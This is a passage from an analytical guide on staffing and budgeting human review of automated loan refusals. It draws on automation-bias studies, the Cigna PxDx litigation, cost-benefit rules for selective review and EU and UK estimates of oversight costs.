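These timings are invented, like the lender's other figures. The three minutes for missing facts is an average, because seven files in ten need no extra time and the other three need about ten minutes of calls and emails. Those three therefore take 22 minutes each to review, and the other seven take 12. A manager who budgeted 12 minutes for every file would be 1,500 hours short over the year, and the reviewers would probably make up the difference by skipping the calls.

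The earlier estimate of £250,000 for checking every refusal allowed ten minutes a file, but a full review takes fifteen. Reading, forming a view, comparing and deciding take nine minutes, and calls and written reasons take six. At fifteen minutes a file, checking refusals before they take effect costs £375,000 a year, the same as reopening them later. Each corrected refusal then costs £208 if the reviewers catch every mistake and £417 if they catch half.

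A lone reviewer with two minutes per file cannot finish reading each one, and in practice will glance at the score and rubber-stamp it.

### Timing the steps in a pilot

The lender can replace the invented timings with real ones in a few weeks. It draws 200 recent refusals at random and gives them to four people with the same skills and pay as the eventual team, because its best underwriters would work faster than that team. The case software logs when each person opens the file, saves a first view, reveals the score, asks for more evidence, decides and saves the reasons. At 15 minutes a file, the 200 reviews take 50 hours and cost £2,500.

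Each reviewer starts with a few practice files, because everyone is slow at first. The timings exclude breaks and meetings because the 1,000 review hours already exclude them. They also exclude time spent waiting for an applicant to reply, but include the minutes a reviewer needs to pick the case up again. Reviewers who know they are being timed may hurry or read more carefully than usual, so the lender should later compare the pilot with its live logs.

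If the timings have a standard deviation of about eight minutes, the average of 200 files will usually be within 1.1 minutes of the true average. Over 30,000 files, that is an uncertainty of 550 hours either way, or £27,500, which a budget can cover.

The catch rate is harder to measure. Among 200 refusals, about 12 will be wrong. If the reviewers notice six, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. To measure it to within ten percentage points, the lender needs roughly 100 refusals that it knows to be wrong. To find them, a senior underwriter would have to decide some 1,700 refusals afresh, which is about £21,000 of work at the reviewers' hourly cost. Planted test cases are cheaper, but people notice more errors when errors are common, so a pilot with many bad files overstates the catch rate.

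The pilot should also count the correct refusals that reviewers overturn. The lender makes 28,200 correct refusals a year. If reviewers overrode 5% of them, the lender would make 1,410 loans that its own policy forbids, more than the 900 good loans it would recover by catching half of the mistaken refusals.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to check claims for common tests and treatments. According to former employees, whose accounts are summarised in Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023), an algorithm flagged claims in which the test didn't match what the company considered acceptable for the diagnosis, and company doctors signed off the refusals in batches.

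In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, published figures from Cigna's internal records. Over two months of 2022, the company's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director refused about 60,000 in a single month. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, published by Becker's, repeats a former Cigna doctor's account that refusing 50 claims took ten seconds.

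At that average speed, 300,000 refusals took 100 hours of doctors' time. At the lender's 15 minutes each, they would have taken 75,000 hours. The system let doctors refuse a claim without opening the patient's file, so the 1.2-second average doesn't measure how fast they read. It also doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. Appeals would have been a poor guide to that because, according to the former employees, Cigna knew that many patients would pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble of appealing.

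Cigna rejects this account. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes its statement that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when it refuses a claim. Cigna says PxDx is a simple, industry-standard process that does not use AI or an algorithm. It has a point about simple rules, since a doctor who opens the file may add nothing if a test is never appropriate for the diagnosis listed. But the doctor has to open the file to notice that a clerk entered the wrong diagnosis.

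Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd granted part of Cigna's motion to dismiss. He found that none of the six named claimants had properly stated a claim for unpaid benefits, but he let them try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Three could not sue over PxDx because a Cigna medical officer had stated that PxDx had not been used on their claims, and they offered no contrary evidence.

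Judge Drozd let other claims go ahead, including one for breach of fiduciary duty, the obligation to run a health plan in its members' interests. The plan required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors controlled the PxDx algorithm. Hilton reports that Drozd held that a plan with that wording doesn't let an algorithm decide, even if "a medical director pushes the button".

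Cigna (2025) answered the complaint that May. The latest filing, *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), dates from 24 August 2026 and names only two remaining claimants. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides asked the judge to let the claimants apply for class status by 29 October 2026, and the trial is currently scheduled for 30 November 2027. A similar class action in Connecticut involves the same witnesses. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

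The lender's only reviewer would not have enough time to read each file, despite spending a hundred times as long on it as Cigna's doctors spent on each claim. Any lawyer who asked for the lender's logs could see this.

### What reviewers notice when the tool is wrong

The clearest measurements of what reviewers catch come from medicine, where researchers can compare each reviewer's answer with a known diagnosis. The EDPS cites an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. By this standard, the lender's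 assumption that reviewers catch half of the errors is optimistic, though a credit file is easier to read than a mammogram.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's advice. All of them had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, and they had 75 minutes, or more than 12 minutes a case, which is close to the lender's 15. Training and time did not prevent errors in the advice from lowering scores. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases, and that group scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the group with sound advice. The trial was small, and the errors were more frequent than a lender would expect.

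The most relevant experiment for lenders comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for jobs or loans.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who, in February 2023, had added up rows of numbers against the clock and played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple and decided how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of tool. A "generic" one took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" one left both out. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants, with the generic tool's grades, the fair tool's grades or no grades, and received more money if the chosen applicant had performed well. The researchers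 warned those with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference. Professionals followed the generic tool as often as the fair one and rated the two as equally fair. They chose fewer Italians with the generic tool, and the shift was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias without a tool. Male professionals slightly favoured women when they chose alone but favoured men with the generic tool.

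Yet these reviewers followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time. Their overrides didn't improve the results, though a manager might have taken them as a sign of independent judgement. Bankers who used the generic tool picked applicants who repaid 110 points on average, against 109 for bankers with no tool. Following the tool's own recommendations would have brought in 120. Override rates are therefore a poor guide to how many errors reviewers catch, because a reviewer can disagree often but do so when the tool is right.

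The tool's lead of ten points is probably inflated, since it was trained on the same 528 people it was grading. The researchers also kept only participants who finished the hiring version within 30 minutes or the lending version within 44, including the instructions and a long questionnaire, so participants spent less than four minutes on each choice. Choosing between two applicants also differs somewhat from checking a refusal.

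An earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found much the same pattern across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working separately, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI at the task. The bankers in the European experiment had no such advantage over the tool, because they saw the same six facts about each applicant as it did.

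Evidence on time pressure is thinner and comes mostly from artificial tasks. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, gave volunteers between 10 and 25 seconds to predict a student's performance with the software's prediction on the screen. Those with more time were more likely to move away from a wrong prediction. Reading a loan file takes longer than 25 seconds, so the result supports the idea that more time helps but can't show how 10 minutes compares with 15.

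In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrated on borderline marks. The workshops were meant to improve screen design and did not measure what share of errors the reviewers caught, but frustrated reviewers are likely to leave, and the organisation then pays to train their replacements.

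### What raises the catch rate, and what it costs

The first option is to have reviewers commit to a view before they see the tool's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. People followed wrong advice less often under these designs than when the advice only came with an explanation. They liked the most effective designs least, so a lender should not choose its review screens by satisfaction survey.

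Reviewers who know that the lender's queue contains only refusals know the tool's answer even if its score is hidden. Adding 3,000 approved applications would help slightly, but a reviewer who always guessed "refused" would still be right ten times out of eleven. Adding as many approvals as refusals would hide the answer properly but double the cost of review. The lender would recover some of that cost because reviewers would also catch bad approvals.

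If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found holds for credit, reviewers also do better when they have facts the tool lacks. An explanation of the score is not enough, because it only describes what the tool did with its own data. If the tool has misread a self-employed applicant's income, a tax return will reveal the error, but a list of risk factors probably won't. The professionals in the European experiment saw pluses and minuses beside each applicant's characteristics and still chose no better than those with no tool. A manager should therefore cut the calls and emails in the lender's fourth step last, although they are the easiest to cut without anyone noticing.

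An override should not take more effort than an approval. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Many case systems require written reasons only when the reviewer disagrees with the tool, so agreeing is the quicker way to finish a file. Michigan's consultants had proposed a similar imbalance. The lender can avoid the imbalance by asking for reasons on every file.

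A lower daily caseload has the weakest support of these measures, at least as a cure for tiredness. The lender's reviewers would handle about 18 files a day. In a trial at 46 breast-screening centres in England, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) changed the order in which the second reader saw a batch of mammograms, so that the two readers wouldn't both be tired for the same images. They found no difference in the number of cancers detected. Those readers were specialists who had chosen this work as a career. A daily limit may still be worth having because it stops managers from clearing a backlog by halving the minutes per file.

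| Measure | Cost to the lender per year | Within the £375,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a view first | £50,000 | Yes |
| Seeking missing facts | £75,000 | Yes |
| Written reasons on every file | £75,000 | Yes |
| Limit of 15 files a day | About £80,000 | No |
| Mixing in 3,000 approvals | £37,500 | No |
| Mixing in 30,000 approvals | £375,000 | No |

More than half of the lender's 15 minutes therefore goes to steps that a hurried reviewer would skip. Better screens and data feeds would add a one-off software cost that depends on the vendor.

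Training is cheap by comparison. Twenty hours for one reviewer costs the lender about £600, at £30 per hour of staff time. Training didn't prevent automation bias among the Pakistani doctors, but reviewers need it to understand the tool at all. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals from the European experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants wanted guidance on overriding the tool and generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms. A page of examples of justified overrides, signed by the head of lending, would address both points and take an afternoon to produce.

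### Ben Green's objection

The technology policy scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a law relying on human reviewers may do harm if they miss so much. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee public bodies' algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask.

Green's second criticism, which follows from the first, is that a promise of human oversight makes a faulty or controversial tool look safe enough to adopt. When the tool fails, the front-line worker who was supposed to stop it gets the blame. Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it.

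One reply to Green is that removing the reviewers doesn't remove the tool. In Michigan, the agency reversed nearly half of the fraud findings that an investigator had handled, but it reversed a larger share of those the computer had made alone. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that even badly instructed staff stopped some mistakes. Green could answer that the agency should never have switched the system on, and with error rates that high he would be right.

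Lawmakers and regulators have become more demanding since Green wrote, as the AI Act and the ICO's draft guidance show. The EDPS warns organisations against using a human to deflect accountability, and recommends that they treat a system as automated wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, want oversight to go beyond simple approval, and ask whether reviewers get enough time. These changes meet part of Green's criticism. But neither the AI Act nor the ICO's draft sets a minimum catch rate, so an organisation can satisfy the wording with reviewers who have never shown that they can find an error.

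Human review may also have value beyond the errors it catches. An applicant with unusual circumstances can explain them to a person, and may value being heard even if the decision stays the same. This is a good reason to offer human intervention to people who ask for it, but a weaker reason to check 30,000 files when most of the applicants will never know that anybody looked.

The lender can apply Green's test by deciding, before the pilot starts, what catch rate would be too low to justify the tool. Suppose the reviewers take their full 15 minutes and still find only a tenth of the wrong refusals. The lender would be paying £375,000 a year for 180 corrections, or more than £2,000 each. It would do better to spend the money on improving the model, and to stop the tool from refusing anyone until the 6% error rate came down.

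## How many reviewers are needed and what they cost

Once the lender has timed its reviews, it can work out how many reviewers to employ by dividing the year's total hours of work by the hours one person can spend on cases in a year. A budget that omits any kind of work will be too low.

### The headcount formula

Reviewers needed = (cases × hours per case + second reviews + appeals + samples) ÷ review hours per reviewer

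The four terms on the top line are all in hours. Cases are decisions that someone reads before they take effect, and second reviews are repeat checks by a colleague. Appeals are requests for human intervention. Samples are automated decisions that staff pick at random and decide again from scratch. The annual budget is the number of reviewers multiplied by £50,000, the cost of each reviewer.

The formula's denominator is each reviewer's 1,000 review hours. That figure already allows for training, meetings and slack, so adding them to the numerator would count them twice. The formula covers only reviewers' time and leaves out other costs, such as the team's manager, the case software, audits and the reserve for correcting past errors.

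### Two designs for the lender

In the first design, a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each of the 30,000 refusals before it takes effect, and a colleague rechecks one in ten. In the second, the tool refuses applicants on its own and the lender offers the safeguards that UK law requires. Its budget is based on an assumed 1,200 appeals (4% of refusals) that take an hour each. Staff also read a random sample of 1,000 refusals.

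| Work | Review every refusal | Automate, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| First reviews | 30,000 × 15 minutes = 7,500 hours | None |
| Second reviews | 3,000 × 15 minutes = 750 hours | None |
| Appeals | None budgeted | 1,200 × 1 hour = 1,200 hours |
| Random sample | None | 1,000 × 15 minutes = 250 hours |
| Total | 8,250 hours | 1,450 hours |
| Reviewers | 8.25 | 1.45 |
| Cost a year | £412,500 | £72,500 |

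The first design costs nearly six times as much as the second. Neither works out to a whole number of reviewers, and rounding down is risky. With eight reviewers, the first design would be 250 hours short, enough to read 1,000 files, and the reviewers would probably hurry to make up the time.

Rounding down to one reviewer would do more damage in the second design. The lender would receive about 100 appeals a month, which need 100 hours of review, but one reviewer has only about 83 hours. The backlog would grow by about 17 cases a month. After five months, a new appeal would wait more than a month, and the lender would start missing the one-month limit. The lender therefore needs two reviewers, even if the second spends half the week on other lending work. Two reviewers can also cover each other's holidays.

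The totals depend on assumptions that the lender can only partly check in advance:

| Change in assumption | Review every refusal | Automate, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | £412,500 | £72,500 |
| 20 minutes a file instead of 15 | £550,000 | £76,700 |
| 920 review hours each instead of 1,000 | £448,400 | £78,800 |
| 2,200 appeals instead of 1,200 | £412,500 | £122,500 |

The cost of the first design depends mostly on how many minutes each file takes, which a pilot can measure. The cost of the second depends mostly on how many people appeal, which the lender won't know until it has sent the letters. The estimate of 2,200 appeals is based on Michigan's appeal rate of about 7%. The two designs would cost the same if 8,000 people appealed, which is more than a quarter of everyone refused.

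The first design would also lead to some appeals, because a cautious lender lets people challenge a decision even after a reviewer has taken part. If 1% of refused applicants appealed, the lender would need another 300 hours, or £15,000.

### How many errors each design corrects

Suppose reviewers catch half of the wrong refusals they read, which is optimistic compared with the results of the mammogram experiment. In the first design, they correct 900 of the 1,800 wrong refusals on first review. Second reviewers read a tenth of the files, where 90 wrong refusals remain, and catch 45 of them, bringing the total to 945.

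In the second design, if wrongly refused applicants appeal at the same 4% rate as everyone else, 72 of them would appeal, and an hour's review with new evidence might correct all 72 refusals. Reviewers would also catch 30 of the roughly 60 wrong refusals in the sample. That makes about 100 corrected refusals in total, or more if people with a good case were more likely to appeal.

The first design therefore costs £340,000 more and corrects about 840 more refusals. Each extra correction costs the lender roughly £400, which is less than the £600 an average wrongly refused applicant is assumed to lose, but the benefit goes to the applicant rather than the lender.

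The second reviews cost £37,500 and correct 45 refusals, or £833 each, which is poor value for correcting errors. They are more useful for measuring how many errors the first reviewers catch. If the second reviewer finds 90 real errors without seeing the first answer, and the first reviewer had caught 45 of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is about one half. This estimate is too high when both reviewers miss the same difficult files, which is likely if they had the same training.

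### How large the sample should be

The right sample size depends on how precisely the lender wants to know its error rate. To get within a margin e of the true rate 95% of the time, it needs about 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e² files, where p is the share of refusals it expects to be wrong. With p at 6% and a margin of 1.5 percentage points, it needs about 960 files, which it rounds up to 1,000.

| Files in the sample | Margin if 6% are wrong | Cost at 15 minutes a file |
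|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.9 points | £3,125 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | £12,500 |
| 4,000 | 0.7 points | £50,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many files. The sample size needed hardly depends on the number of refusals, so a lender ten times as large would need about the same sample and would pay about a tenth as much per refusal.

These margins assume that the person reading the sample recognises every error. The lender's reviewers would catch 30 of the 60 wrong refusals in 1,000 files. If they also overturned 2% of the correct refusals by mistake, that would add 19 wrong overrides. The lender would then count 49 errors and report a rate of 4.9% instead of the true 6%, and the gap would be that small only because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. A sample meant to measure the tool therefore needs a more careful reading than a live case. At the same rate of pay,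 spending 30 minutes on each file would cost £25,000. Senior underwriters would cost more, but the lender needs only a few hundred hours of their time.

An overall sample can also miss a problem that affects one group. If a tenth of refused applicants are self-employed, the 1,000 files will include about 100 of them, and the margin for their error rate will be nearly five percentage points. A lender with reason to worry about a group should draw extra files from it. A fault that affects 1% of refusals harms 300 people a year, but a monthly batch of 83 files has only a 57% chance of including at least one of these cases.

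### When a single case is worth reviewing

The lender doesn't have to treat all its refusals alike. For any one refusal, it can compare what happens with and without a review.

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L, where p is the chance that the refusal is wrong and L is the loss if it is. With a review, three costs replace it. The reviewer may miss the error, which costs p × (1 − d) × L, where d is the catch rate. The reviewer may overturn a correct refusal, which costs (1 − p) × f × M, where f is the chance of a wrong override and M is what one costs. The lender also pays for the reviewer's time. Subtracting one side from the other gives the rule. Review pays when

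p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M > cost of the review

The lender's average refusal has a 6% chance of being wrong. L is £600, the figure used to estimate compensation, and f is 2%. M, the cost of a wrong override, is £200, assuming one in 25 of the resulting loans loses £5,000. A 15-minute review costs £12.50.

At a catch rate of 0.5, the first term is 0.06 × 0.5 × £600, or £18.00, and the second is 0.94 × 0.02 × £200, or £3.76. The gain is £14.24, so a review is worth £1.74 more than it costs. At a catch rate of 0.3, the gain is £7.04 and the lender loses £5.46 on every file. The break-even catch rate is about 45%. The decision to employ eight reviewers can depend on the catch rate, which most organisations have never measured.

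The result is almost as sensitive to the size of the loss. At a catch rate of 0.5, checking the average refusal pays only if a wrong refusal costs at least £542. The rule doesn't specify whose losses to count, and a lender that counted only its own lost profit on the loan, say £200, would conclude that it should not review the average refusal.

At a 2% rate, the lender's reviewers would make 564 wrong overrides and 900 right ones a year, so nearly two in five overrides would be mistakes. A colleague could check every override before the loan goes out, which would take 366 hours a year. But reviewers would then find it easier to agree with the tool. Checking a random tenth of all files instead would avoid this.

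### Reviewing only the riskiest refusals

Suppose the lender can pick out the 6,000 refusals most likely to be wrong, perhaps because they fall just below the threshold or because the credit report and bank statements don't match. These files contain 1,080 of the 1,800 errors, so 18% of them are wrong. The other 24,000 contain 720 errors, or 3%.

| Refusals | Chance of error | Catch rate | Gain per file | Gain less £12.50 | Over a year |
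|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30,000 | 6% | 0.5 | £14.24 | £1.74 | £52,200 |
| All 30,000 | 6% | 0.3 | £7.04 | −£5.46 | −£163,800 |
| Riskiest 6,000 | 18% | 0.5 | £50.72 | £38.22 | £229,320 |
| Other 24,000 | 3% | 0.5 | £5.12 | −£7.38 | −£177,120 |

Checking every case looks barely worthwhile, because the gain on the risky fifth only just exceeds the loss on the rest. Checking only the 6,000 cases in that fifth takes 1,500 hours and costs £75,000. It corrects 540 refusals at about £139 each, and would still be worth the cost if reviewers caught only 15% of errors.

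Adding these reviews to the second design brings the total to 2,950 hours, or about three reviewers and £147,500 a year. The lender would correct more than half as many refusals as it would by checking them all, for little more than a third of the money. The saving depends on the assumption that a fifth of the files contain three-fifths of the errors. A pilot could test this by comparing the error rates of files the lender has marked as risky and the other files.

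A related, older rule comes from pattern recognition, where a "reject option" lets a machine decline to answer and pass the case on. A reject in this sense is a referral, not the refusal of a loan. Chow worked out the best rule for such referrals in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* sets out the cost version, in which the machine should decline whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed cost of declining.

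The lender's rule becomes Chow's if reviewers never make a mistake. With d at 1 and f at 0, a refusal is worth reviewing when p × £600 is more than £12.50, so when the chance of error is above 2.1%. The other 24,000 refusals would then be worth reviewing too, since their average chance of error is 3%. If reviewers catch half the errors and make some of their own, the threshold rises to 5.4%. If they catch only 30%, it rises to 9%. A lender with weak reviewers should therefore send them fewer cases.

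Chow's rule also needs reliable probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and referrals when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. The tests used remote-sensing images, not loan files, but lenders face the same problem. If a tool misreads self-employed applicants' income, it will give wrong refusals high confidence scores, and a lender that reviews only low-confidence cases will miss them. The lender would do better to refer self-employed applicants at a lower estimated chance of error, or to estimate that chance from past reviews instead of from the tool.

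### When reviewers are busy

The £12.50 is the right cost only while reviewers have time to spare. When they are fully occupied, reading one more file means leaving another unread or delaying it.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models when to send questions to human experts if those questions must wait in a queue. A language model answers each question and attaches a level of confidence, for example by answering several times and measuring how often its answers agree. The system then either gives the answer or sends the question to the experts. The model assigns a cost to wrong answers, to the experts' work and to each period a question spends waiting. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to send a question to the experts when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the marginal cost of review, including the extra delay to later questions,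 so the threshold depends on the length of the queue.

Waiting costs rise faster than the length of the queue. If the experts finish one case per period, the total cost of clearing b cases is proportional to b × (b + 1) ÷ 2. A queue of 40 cases adds up to 820 periods of waiting, and a queue of 80 adds up to 3,240, about four times as many. On medical questions, Saketos and colleagues found that allowing for the queue was essential whenever experts worked more slowly than cases arrived, but made no difference when they cleared each case before the next one came in.

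This is a reason for the lender to review fewer files in a busy week rather than review them faster. If a backlog doubled the true cost of a review to £25, the threshold for the lender's reviewers would rise from 5.4% to about 9.5%. The lender would automatically refuse files between those two thresholds, with the usual safeguards, and reviewers would still spend 15 minutes on each remaining file.

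The Stockholm researchers also addressed a problem with selective review. The system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert checks it, so a group of cases that seems safe early on may never be checked again. Their method starts by assuming that the machine is less accurate than its record suggests, and relaxes that assumption as reviews are completed. The lender could do the same. If a senior underwriter finds two errors in 100 refusals from an apparently safe group, the true error rate could still be as high as 7%, above the 5.4% threshold, so reviews should continue. If the underwriter finds 20 errors in 1,000, the true rate is unlikely to exceed about 3%, and the lender can stop. It should still sample the group afterwards, because the method assumes that the machine's accuracy stays constant, while a lender's tool and applicants both change.

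Their experts also always give the right answer, which makes the policy favour review more than the lender's rule does. The experts share a single pool of capacity, whereas *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives each agent its own long-run limit to reflect availability, workload or staffing. Individual limits matter if the lender has only one person who understands self-employed accounts. The team may have enough hours in total while that person's queue grows every week, so the lender should run the headcount formula separately for each skill.

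The catch rate may also fall as the day goes on. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as changing with cumulative workload, and sets both a minimum and a maximum amount of work for the person. The English breast-screening trial gives this idea little support. Even so, if the lender checks every refusal, a fall in the catch rate from 0.5 to 0.4 would make the average review cost more than it gains.

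### Where the law overrides the calculation

The rule finds the cases in which review is worth its cost. Several legal duties apply whatever the answer.

The UK GDPR entitles an applicant to human intervention however likely the refusal is to be right, so the lender has to review appeals even though it would turn most of them away if it followed the rule alone. An appeal takes an hour and costs £50, while even a reviewer who caught every error and made none would gain an average of only 0.06 × £600, or £36, by looking at a typical refusal. The lender also can't stop accepting appeals when the team is busy, although the best policy in the queue model is to send nothing more once the queue is full. It therefore has to budget for appeals first and use the remaining time for the refusals it selects.

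Where the law requires a person for every decision, as when an EU platform closes a courier's account, the number of cases in the formula is the total number of decisions. The case-selection rule can then at most show which cases need more of a reviewer's time.

Selecting cases by the size of the loss can also be unfair. The £600 is an average based on a £5,000 loan. On the same terms, someone refused £1,000 would lose about £120 in extra interest, and someone refused £20,000 about £2,400. If the lender used these amounts in the rule, it would not review the small loan even with an 18% chance of error, because the gain would be £7.52, but it would review the large loan at a 3% chance, with a gain of £32.12. Reviewers would spend their time on people who borrow the most, though £120 may matter more to a poorer applicant than £2,400 does to a richer one. If women or disabled people tend to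 ask for smaller loans, the lender could also face a claim of indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 and would have to justify the practice. Using the same £600 for everyone avoids these problems at little cost.

The score that ranks refusals for review could add its own bias. When the ICO audited AI recruitment tools, it found some that inferred gender or ethnicity from names or application text without a proper basis. A lender's ranking could do the same by accident if it used names or postcodes, and the people affected would never know that their refusals had been ranked low for review.

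### What official estimates leave out

The lender's designs cost £72,500 and £412,500 a year. The best-known official estimate of the cost of human oversight is €7,764 a year per AI system. It comes from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone prepared for the European Commission before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

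| Item | How the consultants arrived at it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated staff | A tenth of an experienced data scientist's post | €6,400 |
| Software | Upgrades, for example to detect anomalies | €500 |
| Administrative time | 1,620 minutes at €32 an hour | €864 |
| Total | | €7,764 |

The 1,620 minutes consist of 600 for hiring, 540 for software and 480 for training. None of that time is for reading cases. A tenth of one lender reviewer's time would provide 100 review hours, enough for 400 of the 30,000 refusals.

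The consultants knew the figure was weak. They wrote that the requirement does not fit their standard tables easily, because nobody could say what kind of oversight the law would demand. One kind they listed was a person validating each output before it takes effect, such as a refusal of social security benefits, but they did not estimate what this would cost.

A deeper problem is that the consultants tied oversight costs to the price of the system, while reviewers' work depends on the number of decisions. They took a typical AI system to be worth €170,000 and expressed each cost as a share of that price, so a system costing twice as much counts as two units and is assumed to need twice the oversight. A tool that refuses 300 people a year and one that refuses 30,000 would get the same oversight budget if they cost the same to build. The consultants also chose not to distinguish the companies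 that build AI from those that use it, which hides the deployer's largest cost. This method is defensible for estimating a law's total effect on an economy, but the result is unsuitable as a deployer's staffing budget.

In the study, compliance cost a total of €29,277 a year for each system, or 17% of the system's price, and human oversight made up about a quarter of that total. The 17% figure led to a public argument. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, Mueller used the Commission's assessment to claim that the law would cost a small firm with a high-risk system up to €400,000.

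CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that he had applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. The 17% was also meant for companies that were not already doing any of the required work.

The study's own tables support the reply. Its highest estimates for the EU from 2021 to 2025, which include every AI system and make no allowance for existing practice, add up to about €31.3 billion. Counting only 10% of systems and allowing for existing practice reduces the total to about €2.4 billion. But the 10% was an assumption, within the 5% to 15% that the Commission expected, and CEPS was defending its own work.

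The €400,000 has a different origin. It roughly equals the study's highest price for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, plus €71,400 for a year's maintenance. Mueller told a reporter that his figure took this cost into account, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had such systems and that including the cost would be "misleading". CEPS adds that only builders of high-risk AI need a quality management system. A lender that buys its tool would not pay this cost directly, though the vendor might pass some of it on.

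The two sides disagreed about how many systems the law would cover and how much work companies already did. Neither questioned the €7,764 figure, so even the higher estimate includes no money for people to review individual cases.

The British estimate, £111 for reading the draft guidance, is narrower still. The ICO gives no figure for handling people's requests and attributes most of that cost to the legislation, not the guidance. This is normal for an impact assessment, which measures the difference one document makes.

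The ICO estimates that 44,000 UK businesses use automated decision-making. If each read the guidance once, the total cost would be about £4.9 million, less than the cost of full review at twelve lenders like the invented one. The ICO's assessment also cites an estimate that the new law will save businesses £4.7 million a year in legal advice, and a Department for Work and Pensions estimate that its algorithms for detecting benefit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. The ICO plans to revise the assessment when it publishes the final guidance.

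## Who reviews, who holds the budget and what compliance and legal staff do

Suppose the invented lender needs about three reviewers to check its 6,000 riskiest refusals, handle appeals and read a random sample. It still has to choose which department employs them. A manager who earns a bonus for fast decisions has a reason to hurry reviewers, and a compliance officer who reviews files can't credibly inspect those reviews afterwards.

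### Three kinds of control

Large organisations commonly split control of a risky activity among three groups. The business unit that carries out the activity is responsible for the decisions and their consequences. Compliance and risk staff set the rules and test whether the business unit follows them. Internal audit, which reports to the board and not to the managers it inspects, checks both. The Institute of Internal Auditors described this arrangement in 2013 as the "three lines of defence" and revised it in 2020 as the Three Lines Model.

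At the lender, the head of lending is accountable for a wrong refusal, whether software or an underwriter made it. Compliance requires reviewers to read the bank statements before they look at the score, then checks the log for 50 reviewed files to see whether they did. An auditor later asks how compliance chose the 50 files and what it did about the files where reviewers had broken the rule.

The arrangement fails when each group assumes that another has checked the decisions. Compliance staff can see from a log that a reviewer had a file open for 15 minutes, but few could say whether the lender should have granted the loan. If compliance relies on the log and the auditor relies on compliance's tests, nobody outside the lending department judges whether a refusal was right. To avoid this, a senior underwriter from outside the review team could decide some of compliance's 50 files afresh.

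| Role | Before launch | In operation | After a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business unit | States the tool's purpose and sets the pass mark | Runs the tool and answers for its decisions | Corrects the decision and any faulty rule |
| Compliance | Writes the rules on review, overrides and explanations | Tests reviewed files against the rules | Looks for other customers with the same problem |
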